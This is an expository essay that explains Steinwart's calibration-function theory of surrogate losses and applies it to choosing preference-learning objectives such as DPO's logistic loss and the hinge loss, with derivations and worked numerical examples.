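# Comparing loss functions by calibration and risk: Steinwart's theory and the choice of preference-learning objectives

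## Target losses, surrogate losses and learning from comparisons

A loss function measures how bad a prediction is, given the correct answer. Machine-learning systems learn by adjusting their parameters until the average loss over a set of examples is small. The loss that best states the goal is often a bad one to train on, so practitioners train on a more convenient one, called a surrogate loss, and rely on good performance on the surrogate leading to good performance on the original. The theory of surrogate losses determines when this happens. Ingo Steinwart, a mathematician now at the University of Stuttgart, gave the theory a general form in *How to Compare Different Loss Functions and Their Risks* (2007). It predates today's language models but applies almost unchanged to a standard way of training them, in which people choose between two responses to the same prompt and the model learns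 from their choices.

Suppose that a developer has a file of such choices and must pick a loss. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a software library for training language models, lists several. The default, "sigmoid", fits a logistic regression to the choices. Other options include a hinge loss, which is zero once the better response leads by a set margin, and IPO, which was introduced with the argument that the default can overfit. All of these push the model towards the response that people chose, but they differ in how hard they push and where they stop. Benchmark scores may show which loss did best on some set of tasks, but they don't show whether a given loss would lead to the right answer even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. That seems the first thing to ask, because if a loss has its minimum in the wrong place, better training only moves the model closer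 to the wrong answer.

### Losses and risks

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label and $f(x)$ for the number that a predictor $f$ outputs. A loss $L(x, y, f(x))$ is a nonnegative number, smaller for better predictions. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss on a fresh example from the data distribution $P$:

$$\mathcal{R}_L(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\big[L(x,y,f(x))\big].$$

We observe only a sample from $P$, so we estimate the risk by the average loss on the sample, called the empirical risk. *Loss Functions and Their Risks*, a chapter of Steinwart and Andreas Christmann's textbook *Support Vector Machines* (2008), defines the Bayes risk, $\mathcal{R}^*_L$, as the infimum of the risk over all measurable functions. Measurability is a very mild technical condition, so the Bayes risk is in effect the best that any predictor could do. The excess risk, $\mathcal{R}_L(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_L$,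 is how much the risk of $f$ could still be reduced.

In the simplest case, the label is $+1$ or $-1$ and the sign of $f(x)$ is the prediction. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong sign and 0 for a right one, so its risk is the error rate. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the label at $x$ is $+1$. Where $\eta = 0.7$, a positive prediction is wrong 30% of the time and a negative one 70%. No prediction can have an error rate below 30% there, so the negative prediction has an excess risk of 0.4 and the positive one has an excess risk of zero. The Bayes risk over the whole distribution is the average of $\min(\eta, 1-\eta)$. Because an error rate of 30% may be the lowest possible, the theory compares excess risks rather than raw risks.

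The 0-1 loss here is the target loss, the one the developer wants to minimise. Training on it directly is impractical for two reasons. First, it jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else, so a small change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged and gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Second, there is no known efficient method that works in general without gradients. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, calls minimising the 0-1 loss over a sample "typically NP-hard", meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. According to *Surrogate Loss Functions*, the next chapter of Steinwart and Christmann's book, even approximate solutions are often NP-hard to find.

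A surrogate loss is the loss that training minimises in place of the target. It is usually a convex function of the margin $y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction has the right sign and grows with its confidence. Examples are the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-yf(x)})$ and the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - yf(x))$. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) point out in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that, for models that are linear in their parameters, a convex loss makes the expected loss convex in the parameters too, so the tools of convex optimisation apply. A language model is not linear in its parameters, so the only computational benefit left is a usable gradient. Bartlett and colleagues also mention a statistical benefit. For some very rich classes of functions, one can bound the risk of the predictor that minimises the average surrogate loss on a sample, although no such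 bound is possible for the predictor that minimises the average 0-1 loss.

A trained classifier can go wrong because the sample is finite, because the model class does not contain a good enough function, or because the surrogate loss differs from the target loss. Bartlett and colleagues isolate the third cause by working with exact expectations and allowing every measurable function. Steinwart's theory makes the same idealisation. The resulting condition on the surrogate is a minimum requirement. If a loss fails it, more data and a bigger model will not fix the problem, and even a loss that meets it may still do badly in an actual training run.

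### Comparison data and the losses for it

A comparison consists of a prompt $x$, two responses $y$ and $y'$, and a label $A$, which is $+1$ if the annotator preferred $y$ and $-1$ if the annotator preferred $y'$. Annotators disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, so the theory treats the label as random. The preference probability $\eta(x,y,y')$ is the probability that the annotator prefers $y$. The theory treats a value of 0.7 the same way whether seven annotators in ten always prefer $y$ or each annotator prefers it 70% of the time.

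Most methods add an assumption about $\eta$ that goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model every response has a reward $r(x,y)$, and only the difference of two rewards matters:

$$\eta(x,y,y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A response with a reward one unit higher than the other's wins 73% of the time, and one with a reward two units higher wins 88% of the time. The preference log-odds $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ equal the difference of the rewards. This restricts the possible preferences, because each response has the same reward in every comparison.

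Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the older way of using such data, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with reward modelling: a network learns to give each response a number by minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. This is the logistic loss, applied to the difference of two scores. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy $\pi$ (the language model, viewed as a distribution over responses) that maximises

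$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term penalizes moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Their own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the separate reward model. The derivation is short. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

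$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over all possible responses and hence very expensive to estimate. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. What remains is a score that anyone can compute from the two models,

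$$s_\pi(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

and DPO minimises the logistic loss of $s_\pi(x,y_w) - s_\pi(x,y_l)$ over policies directly. The score measures how far training has raised or lowered a response's probability from where the reference model had it. The choice of loss shows up in the gradient: Rafailov and colleagues work out that each pair pulls on the parameters with a weight of $\sigma(s_\pi(x,y_l) - s_\pi(x,y_w))$, close to one for a pair that the model orders badly wrong and close to zero for a pair that it already orders right by a wide gap. Another loss in the same place would distribute the pull differently.

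Both methods are thus binary classification with an unusual input, a prompt together with two responses. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, cast reward modelling in this form in order to try other losses in it. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, do it for DPO in order to say what the logistic loss is a surrogate for. The natural target is the pairwise 0-1 loss. For a predictor $f(x,y,y')$ that is positive when it favours $y$,

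$$L_{\mathrm{tar}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A\,f(x,y,y') > 0,\\ 1 & \text{if } A\,f(x,y,y') < 0, \end{cases}$$

with a charge of one half for a tie. Its risk is the share of comparisons that the predictor gets wrong. The lowest possible risk is again the average of $\min(\eta, 1-\eta)$, so if annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair, no reward model can agree with more than 70% of their labels. *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise takes a pairwise ranking loss as the target and DPO's logistic loss as the surrogate, though for restricted classes of models.

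### What "recovering the preference" can mean

The pairwise 0-1 loss requires only that $f$ have the correct sign for each pair, positive where $\eta$ is above one half and negative where it is below. We may want more than the correct sign, and the literature on preference losses is easier to follow if we distinguish four goals.

Some losses recover the preference probability itself as well as the sign. Zhang lists the prediction that minimises each common loss at a given $\eta$. For the logistic loss it is the log-odds, which is 0.04 at $\eta = 0.51$ and 4.6 at $\eta = 0.99$, so $\eta$ can be calculated from the prediction. For the hinge loss it is the sign of $2\eta - 1$, which is 1 in both cases. Both losses get the order right, but a hinge-trained model cannot distinguish a near-tie from a near-unanimous preference.

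If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the preference probabilities for all pairs determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Comparisons cannot identify that constant, because adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues show that it also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so finding that policy does not require the constant. If the Bradley-Terry model fails, $\eta$ can still be estimated, but no reward reproduces it.

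The developer ultimately wants a better policy, which Nishimori and colleagues define as one with a higher expected true reward than the reference model. They prove that a learned reward that puts all responses in the right order is enough to achieve this, provided that the reference model can produce every response and that some responses are better than others. However, the right order does not determine how much better the policy will be. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a learned reward gives them 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The learned reward orders them correctly but implies that the top response beats the bottom one 55% of the time, while the true reward implies 88%. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that picks each of the three with equal probability, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward has an average true reward of 1.07, compared with 1.00 for the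 reference model and 1.58 for the policy that is optimal for the true reward.

DPO scores responses relative to the reference model, so the score difference can have the right sign even when the model is more likely to produce the worse response. Suppose the reference model gives the better of two responses a probability of 1% and the worse one 20%, and training changes these to 2% and 10%. The sign is now right because the better response has become more likely relative to the worse one, but the model is still five times as likely to produce the worse response. The sign can also be right when both probabilities fall. Wills and colleagues therefore do not treat pairwise accuracy as a measure of how good the generated responses are.

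In the theory of surrogate losses, a surrogate is calibrated for a target loss if, at each input, any prediction that comes close enough to minimising the surrogate also comes close to minimising the target. Forecasters use the word differently. They call stated probabilities calibrated if, for example, it rained on about 70% of the days to which they gave a 70% chance of rain. The hinge loss is calibrated for the 0-1 loss in the first sense, although it yields no probabilities.

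### From binary classification to Steinwart's two questions

Surrogate losses were in use long before anyone compared their risks with those of their targets. Statisticians wanted losses that were less sensitive to outliers, and computer scientists wanted faster algorithms. In classification, the usual justification was that the surrogate lies above the 0-1 loss, so a small surrogate risk implies a small error rate. This bound is weak when labels are noisy, because the surrogate risk cannot then be small. For example, when the logistic loss is scaled to lie above the 0-1 loss, its expected value at an input with $\eta = 0.7$ is at least 0.88, so the best the bound can guarantee is an error rate of at most 88% there.

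Zhang replaced this argument with a comparison of excess risks. His motivation was partly practical. Logistic regression is justified as a maximum-likelihood method, while support vector machines, which train on the hinge loss, are not, but there was no evidence that logistic regression classified better. His theorem covers both methods. Suppose that a convex loss of the margin has its minimum on the correct side of zero, and that its excess at the undecided prediction $f = 0$ is at least a constant times $|\eta - \tfrac12|^s$ for some $s \ge 1$. Then the excess error rate of any measurable function is at most a constant times the $s$-th root of its excess surrogate risk.

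Bartlett and colleagues found the exact condition under which such a bound exists, without assuming convexity. They call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every $\eta$ other than one half, the lowest achievable expected loss is strictly higher when the prediction is restricted to the wrong sign or zero. For losses with this property, they derive the best possible bound that holds for all distributions; no useful bound exists for other losses. Steinwart and Christmann call this result the "big breakthrough" for margin-based losses.

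All of this concerned a single target loss, the 0-1 loss with two labels. Steinwart's 2007 article allowed any target loss, which extended the theory to regression, classification with unequal costs, and the detection of regions where data are dense. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) describes his tools as a generalisation of those of Bartlett and colleagues, but too abstract to use on problems with many labels without considerable work for each loss. This difficulty mostly doesn't arise with preference data, since a comparison has only two outcomes.

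The theory answers two questions, which *Surrogate Loss Functions*, following the 2007 article closely, states for a target loss $L_{\mathrm{tar}}$ and a surrogate $L_{\mathrm{sur}}$. One is about convergence. For which surrogates does

$$\mathcal{R}_{L_{\mathrm{sur}}}(f_n) \to \mathcal{R}^*_{L_{\mathrm{sur}}} \quad\text{imply}\quad \mathcal{R}_{L_{\mathrm{tar}}}(f_n) \to \mathcal{R}^*_{L_{\mathrm{tar}}}$$

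for every sequence of measurable functions $f_n$? A yes means that training which drives the surrogate risk to its minimum also reaches the target in the limit, but the limit may be a long way off. Hence the other question, about rates: for which surrogates is there an increasing function $\Upsilon$, continuous at zero and with $\Upsilon(0) = 0$, such that

$$\mathcal{R}_{L_{\mathrm{tar}}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{L_{\mathrm{tar}}} \;\le\; \Upsilon\big(\mathcal{R}_{L_{\mathrm{sur}}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{L_{\mathrm{sur}}}\big)$$

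for every measurable $f$? The shape of $\Upsilon$ matters a good deal in practice. If it is a square root, a developer who wants to cut the guaranteed excess on the target by a factor of ten has to cut the excess on the surrogate by a factor of a hundred; if it is a straight line, a factor of ten will do.

Neither question involves the algorithm that produced $f$, so results from the era of support vector machines also apply to DPO once $(x,y,y')$ replaces the input. This is also why Wills and colleagues claim no novelty for that part of their analysis. However, both questions allow $f$ to be any measurable function of the prompt and the two responses, whereas reward modelling and DPO consider only differences of two scores.

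## Steinwart's calibration function

Both of Steinwart's questions concern risks, which are averages over an unknown data distribution. He therefore compares the two losses first at a single input, where the only unknown is how often each label occurs, and then averages over the inputs. The comparison at a single input yields the calibration function, which one can work out by hand for the common losses.

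### One input at a time

Fix an input $x$ and write $Q$ for the distribution of the label there. If a predictor outputs the number $t$ at $x$, its expected loss at that input is the inner risk, and the lowest value that any $t$ can give is the minimal inner risk:

$$\mathcal{C}_{L,Q,x}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[L(x,y,t)\big], \qquad \mathcal{C}^*_{L,Q,x} = \inf_{t\in\mathbb{R}} \mathcal{C}_{L,Q,x}(t).$$

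With two labels, $Q$ is determined by a single number $\eta$, and the inner risk is $\eta$ times the loss for the label $+1$ plus $(1-\eta)$ times the loss for the label $-1$.

Nature draws an example by drawing an input and then a label for it, so the risk of $f$ is the average over inputs of the inner risk at $f(x)$. The Bayes risk splits up in the same way:

$$\mathcal{R}_L(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{C}_{L,P(\cdot|x),x}(f(x))\big], \qquad \mathcal{R}^*_L = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{C}^*_{L,P(\cdot|x),x}\big].$$

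The second equation is less obvious than the first, because its left side is an infimum over functions and its right side is an average of infima over numbers. The left side is at least as large as the right because no function can do better at any input than the minimal inner risk there. For the reverse inequality, we choose at each input a prediction whose inner risk is within $1/n$ of the minimum. These choices define a function whose risk is within $1/n$ of the right side, and $n$ can be arbitrarily large. The only remaining requirement is that this function be measurable. *Surrogate Loss Functions* contains a proof that the predictions can be chosen to make it so, under a mild technical condition on the space of inputs.

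If the Bayes risk is finite, subtracting the two equations shows that the excess risk is the average of the inner excess risks $\mathcal{C}_{L,P(\cdot|x),x}(f(x)) - \mathcal{C}^*_{L,P(\cdot|x),x}$. Suppose the data consist of two equally frequent pairs with preference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and we train on the hinge loss. For $\eta$ between one half and one, the inner hinge risk is minimized at $t = 1$, where it equals $2(1-\eta)$. The minimal inner risks are therefore 0.8 and 0.2, and the Bayes risk is 0.5. A predictor that outputs $-0.5$ on the first pair and $1$ on the second has inner risks of 1.1 and 0.2. Its excess hinge risk is 0.15, all from the first pair, where the sign is wrong. Its excess error rate is 0.1, because a wrong sign at $\eta = 0.6$ raises that pair's error rate by 0.2 and the pair makes up half of the data.

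The inner excess depends on the data distribution only through the label distribution at $x$, so we can compute it once for each possible label distribution $Q$ without knowing which inputs are common. We could minimise at each input separately because the predictor may be any measurable function, so its value at one input does not constrain its value at another. This does not hold when predictions are differences of scores, because the predictions for $a$ against $b$ and for $b$ against $c$ then determine the prediction for $a$ against $c$.

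### The definition and the key inequality

Suppose that at every input, each prediction that minimises the surrogate's inner risk also minimises the target's. Then any function that attains the surrogate Bayes risk also attains the target Bayes risk. This is true but not much use. A minimiser may not exist: where $\eta = 1$, the logistic loss keeps falling as $t$ grows and never reaches its infimum of zero. And where one does exist, training will come near it but will hardly ever hit it. We need a version for predictions that are nearly optimal, so define

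$$\mathcal{M}_{L,Q,x}(\varepsilon) = \big\{t \in \mathbb{R} : \mathcal{C}_{L,Q,x}(t) < \mathcal{C}^*_{L,Q,x} + \varepsilon\big\},$$

the set of predictions whose inner excess is below $\varepsilon$. For a given $\varepsilon$ on the target, we would like to know how much excess on the surrogate we can tolerate. That is, we want the largest $\delta$ for which every prediction in $\mathcal{M}_{L_{\mathrm{sur}},Q,x}(\delta)$ also lies in $\mathcal{M}_{L_{\mathrm{tar}},Q,x}(\varepsilon)$. Steinwart's calibration function is this tolerance:

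$$\delta_{\max}(\varepsilon, Q, x) = \inf_{t \,\notin\, \mathcal{M}_{L_{\mathrm{tar}},Q,x}(\varepsilon)} \mathcal{C}_{L_{\mathrm{sur}},Q,x}(t) - \mathcal{C}^*_{L_{\mathrm{sur}},Q,x}.$$

The calibration function at $\varepsilon$ is the lowest surrogate excess among all predictions whose target excess is at least $\varepsilon$. If there are no such predictions, the value is infinite by convention, since the target excess then stays below $\varepsilon$ however large the surrogate excess is. Raising $\varepsilon$ can only remove predictions from this set, so the function never decreases.

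A surrogate loss is calibrated exactly when $\delta_{\max}$ is positive for every $\varepsilon > 0$, at every input and for every label distribution under consideration. If $\delta_{\max}$ is zero for some $\varepsilon$, predictions can come arbitrarily close to minimising the expected surrogate loss while their expected target loss remains at least $\varepsilon$ above its minimum.

Everything that Steinwart later proves about whole risks rests on one inequality. Provided that both minimal inner risks are finite, every prediction $t$ satisfies

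$$\delta_{\max}\big(\mathcal{C}_{L_{\mathrm{tar}},Q,x}(t) - \mathcal{C}^*_{L_{\mathrm{tar}},Q,x},\; Q, x\big) \;\le\; \mathcal{C}_{L_{\mathrm{sur}},Q,x}(t) - \mathcal{C}^*_{L_{\mathrm{sur}},Q,x}.$$

To prove this, let $\varepsilon$ be the target excess of an arbitrary prediction $t$. Then $t$ is not in $\mathcal{M}_{L_{\mathrm{tar}},Q,x}(\varepsilon)$, because membership requires an excess strictly below $\varepsilon$. The infimum in the definition is therefore taken over a set that contains $t$, so the surrogate excess of $t$ is at least that infimum.

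The inequality guarantees that a small surrogate excess forces a small target excess, but a large surrogate excess does not imply a large target excess. At $\eta = 0.6$, a prediction of $5$ has a hinge excess of 1.6, eight times that of an undecided prediction of $0$. The prediction of $5$ is overconfident, but its sign is correct, so its excess under the 0-1 loss is zero.

No increasing function can give a stronger inequality of the same kind. Suppose an increasing function $\delta$ satisfies the inequality for all $t$ in place of $\delta_{\max}$. For any prediction whose target excess is at least $\varepsilon$, $\delta(\varepsilon)$ is at most $\delta$ of that target excess, because $\delta$ is increasing, and this is at most the prediction's surrogate excess, by the inequality. So $\delta(\varepsilon)$ is at most the infimum of the surrogate excess over all such predictions, which is $\delta_{\max}(\varepsilon,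 Q, x)$. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* therefore calls $\delta_{\max}$ the "maximum calibration function", and also counts any positive function below it as a calibration function. This helps when the exact infimum is hard to find, since a lower bound still gives a valid, if weaker, guarantee.

For convex surrogates the search is easy. Suppose that the acceptable predictions, those in $\mathcal{M}_{L_{\mathrm{tar}},Q,x}(\varepsilon)$, form an interval, and that the surrogate's inner risk is finite everywhere and has its minimisers among the exact minimisers of the target. A convex function can only rise as we move away from its minimisers, so among the predictions outside the interval, the cheapest are at its edges. If the edges are $t^-_\varepsilon$ and $t^+_\varepsilon$, then

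$$\delta_{\max}(\varepsilon,Q,x) = \min\big\{\mathcal{C}_{L_{\mathrm{sur}},Q,x}(t^-_\varepsilon),\ \mathcal{C}_{L_{\mathrm{sur}},Q,x}(t^+_\varepsilon)\big\} - \mathcal{C}^*_{L_{\mathrm{sur}},Q,x},$$

where an edge at infinity counts as infinitely expensive. An infimum over infinitely many predictions has become a comparison of at most two numbers.

### Hinge, squared and logistic loss against the 0-1 loss

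Now suppose the target is the 0-1 loss with two labels. A prediction's excess is then zero if its sign is right and $|2\eta - 1|$ if it is wrong. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $|2\eta - 1|$, no prediction has an excess that large, so $\delta_{\max}$ is infinite. For any smaller positive $\varepsilon$, the search covers exactly the predictions with the wrong sign, so the calibration function is a step function that takes a single value over this range.

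The textbook counts a prediction of zero as positive, whereas the pairwise 0-1 loss for comparisons treats it as a tie, with a loss of one half. The choice makes no difference for a continuous surrogate, because predictions just on the wrong side of zero have almost the same surrogate risk as zero itself.

Take a surrogate of the form $\varphi(yt)$ with $\varphi$ convex. Its inner risk is $\eta\varphi(t) + (1-\eta)\varphi(-t)$, which has the slope $(2\eta-1)\varphi'(0)$ at $t = 0$. If $\varphi'(0)$ is negative, the inner risk falls as $t$ moves from zero towards the right sign, and by convexity it cannot fall in the other direction. The cheapest prediction of the wrong sign is then at the edge, $t=0$, and

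$$\delta_{\max}(\varepsilon,\eta) = \varphi(0) - \mathcal{C}^*_{\eta} \qquad \text{for } 0 < \varepsilon \le |2\eta-1|.$$

The value is how much the surrogate risk falls when the predictor goes from undecided to optimal. We need only the minimal inner risk of each loss.

For the hinge loss, the inner risk on the interval from $-1$ to $1$ is $\eta(1-t) + (1-\eta)(1+t) = 1 - (2\eta-1)t$, which is linear in $t$. The inner risk does not fall any further outside this interval, so its minimum is at $t=1$ when $\eta$ is above one half and at $t=-1$ when $\eta$ is below. In both cases the minimum is $1 - |2\eta-1|$. Subtracting it from $\varphi(0) = 1$ gives the calibration function, $|2\eta-1|$.

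For the squared loss $(1-yt)^2$, the inner risk is $1 - 2(2\eta-1)t + t^2$. Completing the square gives $(t - (2\eta-1))^2 + 4\eta(1-\eta)$, so the best prediction is $2\eta-1$ and the minimal inner risk is $4\eta(1-\eta)$. Subtracting this from $\varphi(0)=1$ leaves $(2\eta-1)^2$.

For the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yt})$, the derivative of the inner risk is $\sigma(t) - \eta$. It vanishes where $\sigma(t) = \eta$, that is, where $t$ equals the log-odds. Inserting this prediction gives a minimal inner risk of $-\eta\log\eta - (1-\eta)\log(1-\eta)$, which is the entropy of the label. Since $\varphi(0) = \log 2$, the value of the calibration function is

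$$\log 2 + \eta\log\eta + (1-\eta)\log(1-\eta),$$

the amount by which the label's entropy falls short of that of a fair coin. At $\eta = 1$ the loss has no minimiser, but the formula still holds, with a minimal inner risk of zero.

| Surrogate | Value for $0<\varepsilon\le\lvert 2\eta-1\rvert$ | $\eta=0.51$ | $\eta=0.6$ | $\eta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\lvert 2\eta-1\rvert$ | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
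| Squared | $(2\eta-1)^2$ | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Logistic | $\log 2$ minus the entropy of $\eta$ | 0.0002 | 0.020 | 0.368 |

On a pair where 60% of annotators prefer the first response, a hinge excess below 0.2 guarantees the right order, while a logistic excess must be below about 0.020. The size of these thresholds is partly arbitrary, so the tenfold difference doesn't mean the hinge loss is ten times as good. Multiplying a loss by ten multiplies its calibration function by ten but doesn't change which predictions minimise it. Even switching the logistic loss from the natural logarithm to base 2 raises its threshold from about 0.020 to 0.029.

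Such multiplication cannot change how the values shrink as $\eta$ approaches one half. Between $\eta = 0.6$ and $\eta = 0.51$, the excess classification risk from a wrong sign falls by a factor of ten. The hinge value also falls by a factor of ten, while the squared and logistic values fall by a factor of about a hundred. Under the squared and logistic losses, a model can therefore get a near-tie wrong with very little excess surrogate risk. This doesn't settle which loss to train on. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* points out that the hinge loss would lead to faster learning if training reduced the excess surrogate risk equally fast for every loss, which is not always the case.

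Rescaling the score, unlike rescaling the loss, leaves $\delta_{\max}$ unchanged. If we replace $\varphi(yt)$ by $\varphi(kyt)$ for some constant $k>0$, the new inner risk at $t$ is the old inner risk at $kt$. Because $k$ is positive, $kt$ runs through all real numbers when $t$ does, and through all predictions of the wrong sign when $t$ does. Both infima in the definition are therefore unchanged. Bartlett and colleagues give an example with the sigmoid loss $1-\tanh(kyt)$, for which the value is $|2\eta-1|$ for every $k$.

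DPO multiplies the difference of the two log-ratios by the coefficient $\beta$ before applying the logistic loss, so $\beta$ is such a factor. If the predictor can take any value on any pair, $\beta$ therefore does not affect how small the surrogate excess must be to guarantee the right order, though it does affect which policy produces a given score.

A convex, decreasing loss can still fail to be calibrated. Bartlett and colleagues construct one by joining two exponentials at zero, $\varphi(t) = e^{-2t}$ for $t \le 0$ and $\varphi(t) = e^{-t}$ for $t > 0$, so that the slope jumps from $-2$ to $-1$. When $\eta = 0.4$, the prediction should be negative. The inner risk is $0.4e^{-2t} + 0.6e^{t}$ to the left of zero, where it is still falling as $t$ reaches zero, and $0.4e^{-t} + 0.6e^{2t}$ to the right, where it rises immediately. The minimum is therefore at zero, and small positive predictions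 have inner risk arbitrarily close to it. The calibration function is zero as a result, and training on this loss could continue indefinitely without settling on the right sign.

### Other targets and restricted label distributions

For continuous losses, the value computed above is exactly the gap that Bartlett and colleagues' criterion requires to be positive, so the calibration function has so far only restated their result. But their derivation starts from a property specific to the 0-1 loss, that a prediction's target excess is either $|2\eta-1|$ or zero. Steinwart's definition uses the target only to determine which predictions are good enough, so the 0-1 loss can be replaced by any other target that defines such sets of predictions.

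One natural alternative is to keep the logistic loss as the surrogate but measure a prediction $t$ by $|\eta - \sigma(t)|$, the error in the preference probability it implies. This target is not a loss in the usual sense, because it depends on $\eta$ and not on an observed label. *Surrogate Loss Functions* calls a target that depends on the label distribution a "template loss". The proof of the key inequality carries over word for word, because it doesn't require the target's inner risk to be an average over labels.

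For the logistic loss the surrogate excess at $t$ has a familiar form:

$$\eta\log\frac{\eta}{\sigma(t)} + (1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-\sigma(t)},$$

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true label distribution and the one that the model implies. The predictions to search are those that imply a probability of at most $\eta-\varepsilon$ or at least $\eta+\varepsilon$. The cheaper of the two edges is the one nearer to one half. At $\eta = 0.6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it lies at a probability of exactly one half, and the calibration function is again 0.020, since a model has to misjudge the probability by at least 0.1 to get the sign wrong. For every $\eta$ the value is at least $\varepsilon^2$, so a small logistic excess always means an accurate probability.

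The hinge loss is not calibrated for this target because its minimiser is 1 at both $\eta=0.6$ and $\eta=0.9$. Since $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, a prediction with zero surrogate excess is off by 0.13 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. No other function in place of $\sigma$ could be right in both cases. Whether a surrogate is calibrated therefore depends on the target as well as the surrogate.

Whether a loss is calibrated may also depend on which label distributions can occur. In regression, for example, suppose the label $y$ is a real number and the target is the distance between the prediction $t$ and the label's mean. The expected absolute loss $|y-t|$ is minimized at the median, which can differ from the mean. If the label is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, the best prediction under the absolute loss is 0, while the mean is 0.4. Among reasonably smooth losses that depend only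 on $y-t$, only multiples of the squared loss have their expected value minimized at the mean for every distribution with bounded support.

Now suppose we know that the labels are symmetric around their mean. The median and the mean then coincide, and the calibration function of the absolute loss is

$$\delta_{\max}(\varepsilon,Q) = \int_0^\varepsilon Q\big(\{y : |y - m| < s\}\big)\,ds,$$

where $m$ is the mean. If the label is uniform between $-1$ and $1$, this is $\varepsilon^2/2$ for $\varepsilon$ up to 1. If the label is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, it is zero up to $\varepsilon = 1$, because every prediction between the two values has the same expected absolute loss. Symmetry alone is therefore not enough, and the labels must also have some probability of falling near their mean. Someone who is confident of both can use the absolute loss, which suffers less from outliers than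 the squared loss. Calibration with respect to a set of label distributions makes that trade explicit.

Density level detection is the framework's application furthest from classification, and it uses no labels. The data have an unknown density $g$ relative to a known reference distribution $\mu$, and the aim is to find the region where $g$ exceeds a threshold $\rho$, for instance to flag everything outside it as unusual. The natural loss at $x$ is 1 if the predictor wrongly places $x$ inside or outside the region, and 0 otherwise. We can't evaluate this loss without knowing $g$.

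The way out is to make up labels. With probability $1/(1+\rho)$ draw a real data point and label it $+1$, and otherwise draw a point from $\mu$ and label it $-1$. By Bayes' rule the probability of a positive label at $x$ is

$$\eta(x) = \frac{g(x)}{g(x)+\rho},$$

which is above one half exactly where $g$ is above $\rho$. Any classifier trained on the artificial labels is then an estimate of the region. The cost of a mistake is not the same as in ordinary classification, however. The original problem weights errors by $\mu$ and not by the mixture of real and artificial points, and converting from one to the other gives a wrong decision a target excess of $1-\eta$, up to a constant factor, in place of $|2\eta-1|$.

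For a continuous surrogate, the height of the calibration function is unchanged, and only the range of $\varepsilon$ over which it applies is different. Every surrogate that is calibrated for the 0-1 loss is therefore also calibrated for density level detection. Where $g = 1.5\rho$, $\eta$ is 0.6, and a wrong decision incurs a target loss of 0.4 and a hinge excess of at least 0.2. Where $g = 1.02\rho$, a wrong decision incurs a target loss of 0.495, but the hinge excess can be as small as about 0.01. As $g$ approaches $\rho$ from above, the target loss approaches one half while the smallest possible hinge excess approaches zero. The calibration function is therefore positive at each input but has no positive lower bound across inputs, and *Surrogate Loss Functions* proves that no surrogate avoids this for density level detection.

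Penalizing the two kinds of error unequally is a milder change of target. Suppose that the penalty is $1-\alpha$ for missing a positive and $\alpha$ for a false alarm. The best rule predicts a positive label wherever $\eta > \alpha$, and predicting the wrong label has a target excess of $|\eta-\alpha|$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, as might suit a screening test, the penalty for a missed case is nine times that for a false alarm, and the rule predicts a positive at any probability above 10%. Steinwart showed that a margin loss calibrated for the 0-1 loss becomes calibrated for this target if one weights its two halves by the same penalties, $1-\alpha$ for positive labels and $\alpha$ for negative ones. For the hinge loss the calibration function is then $|\eta-\alpha|$. Weights in any other ratio fail, because they move the threshold away from $\alpha$ and give the wrong label to every input whose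 $\eta$ lies between $\alpha$ and the new threshold.

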